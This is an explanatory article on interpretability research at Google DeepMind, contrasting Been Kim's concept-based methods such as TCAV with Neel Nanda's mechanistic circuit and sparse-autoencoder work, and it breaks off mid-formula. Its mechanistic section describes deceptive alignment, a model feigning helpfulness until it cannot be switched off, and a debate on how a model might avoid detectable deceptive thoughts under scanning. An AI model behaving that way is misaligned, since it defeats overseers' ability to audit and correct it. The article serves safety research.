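# Concept-based and mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind since the 2023 merger

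## How two interpretability groups came to share one company

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging its Brain team with DeepMind, and the merged unit has two well-known lines of interpretability research. Been Kim and her co-authors, whose work began at Brain, look for ways for people to learn a model's concepts and talk with the model about them. Neel Nanda's team studies the inner workings of language models to find out what matters for safety. The two lines share several assumptions and have produced one paper together, but they differ over what an explanation is for.

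Both groups start from the same puzzle. Anyone who has a trained network's file can print every weight (the numbers that training adjusts) and every intermediate result for a given input, but nobody can tell from the printout why the model refused one question and answered the next. The puzzle was still open in the summer of 2026, when IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, held *Foundations of Interpretability*, a workshop that Kim helped organise. Its premise was that it "remains unclear why or how" neural networks work.

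In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk for newcomers, Nanda (2024) compared the job to working on a compiled program, which runs well but was not written for people to read. His core hypothesis was that models learn algorithms people could understand, because such structure helps them predict the next word, but that training does not reward them for making it legible. Kim wrote the essay *Been Kim* as a Brain researcher just before 2023. She wanted machines that people could ask "Why did you decide that?" and sharply criticized the tools then available. Some produced explanations of an untrained model that looked just like their explanations of a trained one, which suggests they revealed little about what the trained model had learned. She proposed using mathematics alongside the methods scientists use to study people: observation, controlled experiment and "surgery", which, like Nanda's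 approach, involved opening the model up.

### A layer with two numbers

Suppose a language model reads a sentence and one of its layers computes just two numbers. (Real layers compute thousands.) That pair is the layer's activation for the sentence, and one can plot it as a point on a graph.

Researchers can feed a model a few hundred English sentences that mention a dog and as many that don't. If the activations average (1, 0) for the dog sentences and (0, 0) for the others, the arrow from the second average to the first is a direction in activation space that represents the concept of a dog. They call this direction a concept vector.

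A linear probe reads such a direction by multiplying each number in the activation by a weight, adding up the results and comparing the total with a threshold. With weights of 1 and 0 and a threshold of 0.4, the probe outputs "dog" at (1, 0), where the total is 1, and "no dog" at (0, 0), where it is 0. In practice, a computer fits the weights to labelled examples. If the probe also works on new sentences, that is some evidence that the layer represents the feature "mentions a dog" along that direction, but it doesn't show that the model uses the feature. To test that, researchers subtract the arrow from the activation, let the model run on, and see whether the output changes.

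Two numbers would seem to leave room for two features, one to each axis. But three arrows also fit on the page, each of length 1 and each 120 degrees from its neighbours:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| mentions a dog | (1, 0) |
| is in French | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| is rude | (−0.5, −0.87) |

Each feature gets a probe whose weights are the numbers in its own row, and the threshold stays at 0.4. For a polite French sentence about the weather, the activation is the French arrow. The French probe reads 1 and the dog probe reads −0.5, so both are correct. For a polite French sentence about a dog, the activation is the sum of two arrows, (0.5, 0.87). The dog and French probes each read about 0.5, which is weaker than the French probe's earlier reading of 1 but still over the threshold, and the rudeness probe reads −1. The scheme fails on a rude French sentence about a dog, because the three arrows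 cancel, the activation is (0, 0), and all three probes miss their features.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so features interfere with each other when several are active at once. The tradeoff is worthwhile when most features are absent from most inputs.

Superposition would also explain why studying one neuron at a time (here, one of the two numbers) can reveal so little. The first number in the toy layer goes up for dogs and down for both French and rudeness. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated features polysemantic. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few active units, or latents, from a large dictionary, hoping that each latent will match one feature.

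The last term, circuit, means a set of connected components that carry out one identifiable computation. Suppose a later component takes in both the dog reading and the French reading and raises the odds of the word *chien*. The circuit consists of the parts that detect the dog, the parts that detect French and the part that combines them.

All of this work depends on the idea that networks store concepts as linear directions, and the two traditions share evidence for it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a study of the chess program AlphaZero with Kim as senior author, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) call linearity a strong assumption with a surprising amount of empirical support, and cite both Kim's 2018 work and Nanda's 2023 work as that support. They also concede that a method based on this assumption may miss concepts that a network stores in some other way.

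Superposition is less settled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata returns to the field's most famous polysemantic neuron, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks that he and much of the field misread such cases. He blames faults in the architecture of InceptionV1, the early image model that supplied much of the evidence, and says weak tools made the problem worse. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons in the language models it studied are also sparse and can be described concisely. Cammarata offers his account as a working hypothesis. If it holds, it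 removes much of the original reason for training sparse autoencoders. Linear probes would be little affected, because they can read a direction whether or not it lines up with a neuron.

The terms "concept" and "feature" overlap but differ in meaning. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and leaves out irrelevant information. For example, a person who has grasped "beak" can use it to pick out birds. A concept in this sense need not have a name in any human language. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes the same view and adds that most interpretability research has focused on concepts people readily understand. Kim's group is an exception.

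### From Brain and DeepMind to one unit

Kim holds a doctorate from MIT, and an old Google Research staff profile, *Been Kim*, describes her as "a research scientist at Brain". Her best-known method from those years is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which she published in 2018 with Martin Wattenberg, Justin Gilmer, Carrie Cai, James Wexler, Fernanda Viégas and Rory Sayres. It finds a concept vector in an already trained network and measures how much the concept matters to a prediction. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented it at the company's 2019 developer conference. Kim wrote later papers with changing groups of co-authors. These papers searched for concepts automatically or built them into the network from the start.

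DeepMind also studied the inner workings of its own systems before the merger, and worked with Kim on at least one such project. The publication list on Kim's web page includes the 2022 paper *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, which tested whether human chess concepts emerge in a program that taught itself the game. Thomas McGrath was the first author, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, was a co-author.

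Google announced the merger on 20 April 2023. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told his staff that DeepMind and the Brain team from Google Research would join "as a single, focused unit" under his leadership. Zoubin Ghahramani would join the research leadership, reporting to Koray Kavukcuoglu. In a companion note, *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Google Research would keep several fields, including responsible AI, and would report to James Manyika. Neither note mentions interpretability.

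Kim's work on explaining models to the people who use them could easily have counted as responsible AI, which was excepted from the merger. The responsible AI teams stayed in Google Research until April 2024, when Pichai moved them to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (*Building for our AI future*). Had Kim belonged to one of those teams, she would have arrived a year after Brain did.

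She could not have joined Google DeepMind through the 2024 transfer, because she was already there about six months earlier. She signed her New Year essay as a Google Brain researcher, and the title page of the AlphaZero study, dated 26 October 2023, lists her at Google DeepMind alongside Hassabis, McGrath, Nenad Tomašev and Ulrich Paquet. She almost certainly moved with the rest of Brain in 2023. Some of her earlier co-authors may have followed in the 2024 transfer, but Pichai named no individual teams or people.

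### Where the two groups sit

Nanda leads Language Model Interpretability, one area of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of work.) The team's other areas include monitoring AI agents and evaluating alignment. Writing for the team in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the team as the company's main group for technical work on the danger that AI could pose to humanity's survival. They do not say whom the team reports to.

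The name is fairly new in public use. Nanda and seven colleagues still called themselves the mechanistic interpretability team in December 2025, when they published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* to explain a change of strategy. His co-authors were Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Bilal Chughtai, Callum McDougall, János Kramár and Lewis Smith. The same team produced Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's open models.

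Kim's position is less clear, because her web page gives her title, senior staff research scientist, but not her team or manager. Her closest recent collaborators are John Hewitt, Oyvind Tafjord and Robert Geirhos, with whom she wrote *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). All four are at Google DeepMind.

A job advertisement from spring 2025 may describe their team. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Interpretability of LLMs* was a Seattle post on a team that pursued "practical interpretability" and used controllability as its test. The team reasoned that an explanation that helps someone do something useful with a model is probably faithful to the model to some degree. This fits Hewitt and colleagues well, since they have "controllability" in their title and judge their method partly by how well it steers a model's answers. But the advertisement does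 not mention Kim, and shared vocabulary is weak evidence that the team is the same. Whichever team it was, people at Google DeepMind were asking for interpretability that is "directly useful for something" some months before Nanda's team announced its pragmatic turn.

Some of the researchers have moved since then. By June 2026 Conmy, one of the eight co-authors from December 2025, had moved to post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. He describes his aim there as better aligning Gemini, Google's main family of models, and he still publishes with Nanda. Stefan Heimersheim, who did mechanistic research at Apollo Research and then worked at the research organisation FAR.AI until February 2026, is now at Google DeepMind, according to the staff page *Stefan Heimersheim*, which does not give his team. McGrath has left for Goodfire and co-wrote the November 2026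 paper on neurons. Nanda and Kim, the two leading figures, stayed where they were at least into the summer. Shah and Farquhar named Nanda as team lead in July, and IPAM listed Kim under Google DeepMind for its workshop of 31 August to 4 September.

Google DeepMind's leadership changed in August 2026. Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would give up day-to-day management to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu took over the unit, and Jeff Dean, who had been chief scientist across Google Research and Google DeepMind since the merger, left to start a company. Kim's line of work thus lost a chief executive who had co-written both AlphaZero studies. Whether this made any practical difference to either group is not public.

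"Two groups" here means two bodies of published work and the people who wrote them. Nanda's group is also a named team with a lead and a place in the safety organisation. Kim's is a series of papers centred on one senior scientist, and if a single team is behind them, it has no public name.

The two groups have also worked together. In June 2025 Kim, Hewitt, Nanda, Noah Fiedel and Tafjord published a position paper, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, which lists Google DeepMind as the only affiliation for all five. Kim had earlier co-written a paper on testing models for extreme risks with Sebastian Farquhar, now one of the two authors who write for the safety team. In 2024 Nanda publicised a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024*. Its four invited speakers included Asma Ghandeharioun,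 who had written several papers with Kim. One of those papers was about where a language model stores a fact and whether that is the best place to edit it, a topic that would also have suited Nanda's team.

The public record does not show how closely the two groups work together from day to day. The joint paper does not explain how its five authors came to write it, or who drafted which part. It is also not public whether the groups share code or computing budgets, whether they review each other's work before publication, or whether Kim and Nanda share a manager at any level below the head of Google DeepMind.

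## The concept-based view: interpretability should teach people something

Kim divides interpretability into two branches. In Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019), an interview from her time at Google Brain, she described the first as a science in which researchers try to understand every detail of a network. In the second, where she had done most of her work, people need to understand a model "just enough to safely use the tool". She compared this to using a chainsaw. She doesn't fully understand how one works, but the manual explains how to avoid cutting off her fingers. With the manual, she would much rather use a chainsaw than a handsaw, which is easier to understand but would take five hours to cut down the tree.

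People don't think in pixels or activations, so an explanation of a model only helps if it uses concepts they know. A doctor who uses a model to diagnose cancer from cell specimens wants to know whether it responds to fused glands, which doctors look for themselves, or to a bluish tint that should not matter. Kim and her colleagues built TCAV so that the doctor could test a trained model for both. They designed it to leave the model unchanged because Google already had many models in use, and nobody was going to rebuild them all to be interpretable. Kim said that people are easy to fool and that interpretability should tell them when a system is unsafe. She denied that the aim was to make people trust AI.

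### Stripes and zebras

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced TCAV, describes an interpretation as a function from the space of a machine's numbers to the space of human concepts. In TCAV, that function is linear. Nobody can write down the space of human concepts, so the user defines a concept by collecting examples of it. For some concepts, 30 pictures from an image search were enough.

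Suppose again that one layer of a network computes just two numbers, and that the network labels photographs. The user runs photos of striped things and random photos through the network. Say the striped photos' activations cluster around (4, 5) and the random photos' activations around (1, 1). A linear classifier draws a line between the two clusters, and the concept vector is the arrow perpendicular to that line, pointing to the striped side. If the clusters are round and equally spread, the concept vector has the same direction as the arrow from the random cluster's centre to the striped cluster's, which is (3, 4). Scaled to length 1, the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8).

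Whether stripes matter to the label "zebra" depends on the rest of the network, which turns the two numbers into a zebra score. For any zebra photo, a computer can work out how fast that score rises as each number rises. This pair of rates is the gradient. Multiplying the gradient by the concept vector, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

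Here f(x) is the activation for photo x, h is the function from activation to zebra score, and v is the concept vector. S(x) is the rate at which the zebra score would rise if the activation moved a tiny step towards "striped". Five zebra photos might give these values:

| Zebra photo | Gradient | S along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| B | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| C | (3, −1) | 1.0 |
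| D | (−1, 1) | 0.2 |
| E | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 |

The TCAV score is the share of photos in the class for which S is positive, here four out of five, or 0.8. A score near 1 means that stripes push the network towards "zebra", a score near 0 means that they push it away, and a score of 0.5 means that they have no consistent effect. The score doesn't depend on the size of S, so photo D counts as much as photo A. Kim and colleagues noted that the score could take size into account, but chose the share because it is easy to interpret.

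Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so the user repeats the procedure with new random photos, typically 500 times, and runs a t-test to check whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. Suppose five runs for "striped" give 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The mean is 0.8, the standard error is 0.063, and t is 4.7, which is above the threshold of about 3.5 for five runs. Five runs for "dotted" give 0.2, 1.0, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. The mean is 0.6, also above 0.5, but the scores vary so much that t is only 0.7, and the user discards the concept. In the real experiment, "dotted" also scored high for zebras in one layer of the image network GoogLeNet, and the test ruled it out.

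Kim told Quanta Magazine that the test is a comparison with chance, and a concept vector fails if it affects the model just as a random vector does. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) used that form, taking as its baseline the average score of vectors trained only on random images. Either way, the test detects consistency and doesn't measure importance. With 500 runs as scattered as the dotted ones, an average of only 0.54 would pass.

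Many of the results on real networks were as expected. Red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Others revealed biases, such as the weight that a network gave to the concept "female" when it labelled aprons. The best evidence for TCAV came from an experiment in which the right answer was roughly known. Kim and colleagues wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, made the captions wrong at different rates, and trained four networks on these pictures. They then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. TCAV scores closely matched that reliance. Fifty people who were shown saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered, picked the more important concept 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

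The medical case comes closest to the chainsaw manual. A model graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4, and often marked mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that for mild cases the model gave weight to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight. The finding was in medical terms she already used, and it suggested a way to correct the model.

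### Where concept vectors mislead

Much of the criticism of TCAV concerns the examples used to define a concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Sunnie Kim (of Princeton) and colleagues trained vectors for 32 concepts in one network, once with each of two standard image collections. The vectors recognised their concepts well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Two analysts who used different image collections to test "chair" on the same model could therefore be testing almost unrelated directions.

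The choice of random or negative examples also matters. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, then built vectors for signs that skin doctors look for. With random images as the negative set, the classifiers were right only 50 to 65 per cent of the time. With images that experts had marked as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent, but the vectors for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, now resembled each other, probably because they shared a negative set. The team concluded that neither set of vectors could produce meaningful scores. Yet the scores looked plausible, with irregular features counting towards malignancy, as a doctor would expect. This is the most worrying of these results, because an unsuspecting user would have taken the scores as confirmation that the model reasons like a doctor.

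The score can also change from one run to the next. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a user may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They proved that the variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number N of random examples grows, but found that the variance of the score often stops shrinking. In the zebra table, if a new random batch tilts the vector from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), S for photo D goes from 0.2 to −0.2. Photo D then no longer counts toward the score, which falls from 0.8 to 0.6. More examples make the tilt smaller, but the score can still vary because a photo whose true S is zero can come out positive in one run and negative in another.

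Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging many runs of modest size. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) prefer to use all the examples for one good vector and replace the yes-or-no vote with a smooth one, Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and α sets its steepness. With α at 1, photo D's vote moves from 0.58 to 0.42 instead of from 1 to 0, and the overall zebra score moves only from 0.71 to 0.73. This fixes the instability with little downside, but it doesn't correct a vector that represents the wrong thing.

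Wenkmann and Garreau list alternatives that use curved regions or non-linear functions for concepts that no single arrow can capture. Even where a linear classifier works well, a concept's arrow may not mean the same thing from one layer to the next. Nicolson and colleagues proved that arrows in two layers can have the same effect on the model only if the computation between the layers has a very particular form, which they think unlikely in practice. In their synthetic images of coloured shapes, the concept "cross" counted in favour of a class in one layer and against it in the next, though classifiers recognised shapes in every layer with over 93 per cent accuracy. Such complete disagreement occurred in only about 2 per cent of the cases they tried in a standard image network. They advise testing several layers.

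The hardest problem is correlation, which Kim herself helped expose in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019). The team trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90 per cent of the vertical bars were green and 90 per cent of the horizontal ones were red. With enough data, the network learned to ignore colour, so changing only a bar's colour did not change the prediction. TCAV still gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

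A directional derivative measures how a class score changes along a concept's vector, but that vector can also encode other concepts. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with a dataset in which the only red shapes were triangles. The vector for "red" then pointed partly towards "triangle", so a step along it raised the score for "striped triangle". This made red look important to a network that classified every striped triangle in the test set correctly, whatever its colour.

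Goyal and colleagues proposed measuring the causal effect directly, as the average output when one sets the concept to present minus the average output when one sets it to absent:

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the model's output for image I, and "do" means the researcher changes the concept C and leaves everything else alone. This is easy with coloured bars, but changing a street scene or a photograph of a doctor requires a second model to generate the altered image, and that model may have learned the same correlations. The paper acknowledges that its generator probably reduces the problem without removing it.

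TCAV can still be useful. Nicolson and colleagues say that people can keep using concept vectors if they check them. A TCAV score is a reason to run an experiment on the model, but only the experiment can show what the model uses.

### Human concepts and machine concepts

Kim's dissatisfaction went beyond unreliable scores. In a 2022 keynote, reported in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), she described two overlapping spaces, H for the concepts that people can represent and M for those that a machine can. Her example from the part of M outside H was move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators found the move very strange, and it changed the course of the game. With TCAV, a researcher starts from a concept in H and looks for its counterpart in M, so the method can only find concepts in both spaces.

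In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim said that researchers, herself included, had spent years pretending that M equals H. They had forced whatever the machine was doing into human terms because they had nothing better. Her main example was the saliency map, which could look the same for an untrained network as for a trained one. She and her colleagues later proved that for a popular family of these methods, a score of zero for a pixel doesn't show that the model ignores the pixel. On practical questions, such as whether a higher income would have got a loan approved, the methods often did little better than guessing. Kim said the field had built many tools but found few problems they could solve.

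This is good evidence that the tools were bad, but weaker evidence that machines have concepts people lack. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) acknowledge this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They write that either the maps nobody could tell apart really are the same, or the available measures can't express what the machine represents.

Another of Kim's papers, on spurious correlations, gives a better reason for looking outside the overlap. Kim says existing methods can test for a false pattern that someone already suspects, but many can't help with one that nobody has thought of. A doctor, for example, can ask about the bluish tint only after noticing it. In 2019, when Quanta Magazine asked what happens if people don't know what to ask, Kim mentioned work on discovering concepts automatically but played down the need, saying that medical experts usually arrived with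 a list of concepts they wanted to test. By her later talk, she expected a machine's unexpected behaviour to come mostly from the part of M that nobody had listed.

She concluded that people have to enlarge H. She compared this to explaining *jeong*, a Korean word for an affection that grows slowly and is neither love nor liking. A translation isn't enough, so the listener has to learn a good deal about Korean culture and ends up knowing something new. She used the chess study with AlphaZero to try to show that people can learn from a machine in this way. This changes the purpose of interpretability, because in 2019 the manual only had to confirm that the machine shared the doctor's knowledge, and now the reader also has to learn something new from it.

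A listener at the talk raised what is probably the most serious objection, that some of M will stay out of reach however much people learn, and that this part could include the concepts that matter most for safety. The listener asked why not restrict M instead. Kim agreed that M will never equal H and that some of M may be beyond human intelligence, and said that the research community must choose carefully what to learn. But she took the question about restricting M as a proposal to learn all of it, so she did not say why one shouldn't build machines with fewer alien concepts.

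The gap between H and M is also an assumption, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. They expect even apparently shared concepts, such as the sentiment of a text, to differ on close inspection. But in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, a study from Apple, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) found that some concepts inside language models align well with human ones, and that the models organise them in hierarchies that people recognise, with "dog" under "animal". This is evidence against a wide gap for everyday concepts, but it offers little evidence about systems that outperform people, which Hewitt and colleagues expect to widen the gap.

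### The case against a complete map

The February 2025 paper builds on this picture to argue for how interpretability should be done. It starts from three problems. First, people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so each needs a way to refer to the other's. Second, any explanation has to pick a level of abstraction. Nobody regards a full printout of weights and activations as understanding, but a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for position" is too vague to help control anything. Third, researchers are prone to confirmation bias because they like finding human-looking things in networks. The authors suggest that if researchers had really found a model's concept of safety, the teams that train models to be safe would be using it.

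Hewitt and colleagues' remedy is neologisms, new words for machine concepts or for human concepts that the machine lacks. A word survives in a language only if it is general enough to reuse and specific enough to inform, which pushes new words toward a useful level of abstraction. Words can also be combined with one another. An unfamiliar label has the further benefit of reminding readers that the machine's concept probably differs from ours. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would add a subscript M to "sentiment" to mark it as the machine's version. Nicolson and colleagues' work on concept vectors supports this caution, since they found that a vector labelled "red" also encoded "not blue" and "not green", which the English word hides. Hewitt and colleagues tried out their idea with new words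 for the length and variety of a model's answers.

The paper then argues that fully mapping a model's circuits and features "does not scale well" as models grow, and that even a complete map would not solve interpretability. Biologists, for example, have mapped the whole nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* but still don't meaningfully understand the worm.

The worm is a weaker example than it looks, because biologists may fail to understand it for lack of measurements that researchers can already make on an artificial neural network. The worm's wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but not what they do as the animal moves. Researchers studying a network can record every activation on any input, and can change an activation and run the model again.

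Hewitt and colleagues have a better example than the worm in their own paper, the network itself. We have a complete record of the network and still don't understand it. But neither example refutes the view they are attacking, at least as they state it. Its supporters want a map of features "along with their function", which neither a wiring diagram nor a file of weights provides. A mechanistic researcher could accept everything they say about the worm and reply that the field is trying to supply the missing account of function.

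The paper offers no measurements to support its argument from scale, but there is some evidence that people can't absorb long explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to work with explanations built from different numbers of concepts. Participants recognised about 72 per cent of the concepts present in an image when the explanation used 8, and about 57 per cent when it used 32. Most wanted no more than 32. A map of a large language model would have vastly more entries, but nobody would have to read them all. People could look up the entries they needed, and software could search the map for anything suspicious, including things no user would have thought to test with TCAV. If such a map were accurate, it would help with the problem that led Kim to look beyond the overlap. Someone would still have to work out what an unfamiliar entry meant, though, and would be as tempted as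 ever to give it a familiar name.

Accurately locating something in a model may not help people control it, either. Kim and her co-authors on the fact-editing paper were surprised to find that knowing where a language model stores a fact had no correlation with success in editing it. They studied only one way of locating facts and one kind of edit, but they directly tested the hope that finding the relevant part of a model tells people how to change its behaviour.

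Hewitt and colleagues question the demand for exact detail with as little abstraction as possible by asking whether the detail should stop at layers, circuits, single units, the silicon, or the atoms in the silicon. The point is fair, but few people would argue for explanations at the level of atoms. Nanda's comparison with a compiled program already implies a good deal of abstraction, since someone who reverse-engineers a program wants readable source code rather than a longer list of machine instructions.

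The two sides disagree more about whether explanations should be limited to what people can learn. Hewitt and colleagues hold that a concept is useful only if the person being taught can learn it, and they object that mechanistic researchers choose components without regard to what people can understand. A mechanistic researcher could answer that this is deliberate, because the part of a model that causes harm may be hard for people to learn, and a vocabulary chosen for its learners could leave it out.

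## The mechanistic view: take the model apart to find what matters for safety

The mechanistic case starts from the possibility of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to conceal intentions its developers would not accept. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, call this a key source of extreme risk. Two models could give the same helpful answers in every test, one because it aims to help and the other because it is waiting until nobody can switch it off. More tests of the same kind wouldn't tell them apart. But the two would act differently once that moment came, so their weights must differ, and a developer who could read the weights might find the difference.

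Nanda set out this argument while still at the AI company Anthropic. His *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) collects 19 ways the research might reduce existential risk. One is to audit a finished model and deploy it only if the audit finds no sign of bad aims. A less demanding version is to look only for deception. He thought that might be possible even if researchers could only work out what random parts of the model do.

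Nanda argued that looking inside a model could catch one clever enough to fool every other test, because a model gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts internally. He wrote that if he knew aliens were reading his mind, he would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts that their tools would miss. Some of the people he discussed this with disagreed. They suggested that a model expecting a scan might learn to have almost no deceptive thoughts and to act on habits it had prepared earlier. They preferred to use the tools during training, to steer away from deceptive models before a skilled one appeared, whereas Nanda expected that training against a tool would break it. Neither side had experiments to support its view. The argument is still used today. *Understanding AI from the Inside* states that safety training and adversarial testing are not robust to deceptive alignment,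 though it also says it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can do better.

An auditor also needs to find problems that nobody has thought of, which TCAV and linear probes can't do alone. Sparse autoencoders are unsupervised, so they learn from activations without labels. When the Google DeepMind team announced *Gemma Scope* (2024), its public collection of sparse autoencoders, it wrote that researchers never tell an autoencoder which features to look for, and that the team had found structure it did not predict. If this approach works, it helps the doctor who would never have thought to ask about the bluish tint.

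By 2024, mechanistic interpretability was one of the safety team's three "big bets" (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, 2024). The other two were testing models for dangerous capabilities and helping people supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for them to check unaided.

### How Chinchilla picks a letter

Before turning to sparse autoencoders, the team tested whether it could trace circuits in a large model. Earlier studies had used small models, such as a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues studied Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters.

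The researchers looked at how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. A model has to work out which option is right and then output its letter, and the second step is harder for language models than it sounds. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family chose the right letter 26 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. It got 32 per cent when scored on the text of the answers instead, so it had some knowledge that it could not turn into letters. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, chose the right letter 68 per cent of the time. The researchers studied only the step from answer to letter, on six topics where Chinchilla did well.

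Chinchilla is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through 80 layers. Each layer has 64 attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

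Because the total is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each component adds directly to the right letter's score. Suppose the answer is B, and a head adds 2.0 to the logit for B and 0.4 to each of the logits for A, C and D. Subtracting the mean of 0.8 leaves a net contribution to B of 1.2. Lieberum and colleagues averaged this figure over 128 questions for each of the 5,200 heads and MLPs. They found that 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80 per cent of the positive contributions.

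To check that these components determine the model's answer, the team used activation patching. They ran the model on two questions, whose answers might be B and D, then repeated the first run with the 45 components' activations copied in from the second. If those components determine which letter the model chooses, it should now answer D. Patching all 45 recovered most of the model's accuracy on the second question's answer.

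Patching one component at a time gave less clear results. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects, and the team had no satisfying explanation. Later parts of the model may tone down an answer that is too confident, or mixing two runs may disturb the model in ways that never happen in normal use.

Researchers can also see which positions an attention head takes information from. Some of the 32 heads mostly attended to one fixed letter whatever the answer was, and others attended to all four letters about equally. The "correct letter" heads attended to the letter of the right option and raised its score. They relied on earlier heads, called content gatherers, which carried information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. The correct letter heads used this information to find the matching letter.

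An attention head finds its target by comparing a query from the position that receives the information with a key from each position that might supply it. The team compressed the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to three dimensions without hurting the heads' performance. In one head's three-dimensional space, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the right answer's corner.

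The team guessed that this space represented "Nth item in a list". If so, the heads should find the second item whatever its label. The explanation still held after changes to the punctuation and the removal of the prompt's opening sentence. But when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, patching in the compressed queries and keys had only a third to a half of the expected effect. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently used a mixture of position in the list and something specific to the letters A to D.

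Lieberum and colleagues also described what a correct letter head does in a few lines of pseudocode, the kind of result one would hope to get from reverse-engineering a program. But the variable names were only roughly right. For example, the name for an item's number could mislead readers into thinking the code would work with any labels. The researchers concluded that code may be good enough for a coarse account of a circuit, but that a detailed account probably has to use the underlying algebra.

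Shah and colleagues later summed up the study as evidence that circuit methods from small models scale to large ones, which is fair for the methods that locate components. The explanation of what those components compute was less successful, and it matters more for a safety audit. A model's hidden aim would matter most in situations unlike the tests, but in this study the explanation began to fail when only the labels were unfamiliar. Lieberum and colleagues described their results as noisy and at times contradictory.

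The work was also slow because exact patching takes a separate run for every component, so the team developed AtP*, a faster approximation that estimates all the effects at once. Another project studied how a model retrieves a fact, the kind of step the Chinchilla study had left out. It aimed to explain how early MLPs do this and did not succeed, though Shah and colleagues say it produced more evidence of superposition.

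Even a fast and complete circuit study has to start with a behaviour someone has chosen to explain. For example, tracing how a model answers exam questions is unlikely to uncover an aim that plays no part in answering them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder needs only a large supply of activations. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a much longer list f, with one number for each latent. Its second half, the decoder, turns f back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

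f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are tables of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each latent has a row in E, which works much like a linear probe, and a column in D, which is the latent's direction in activation space. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over billions of activations:

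L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

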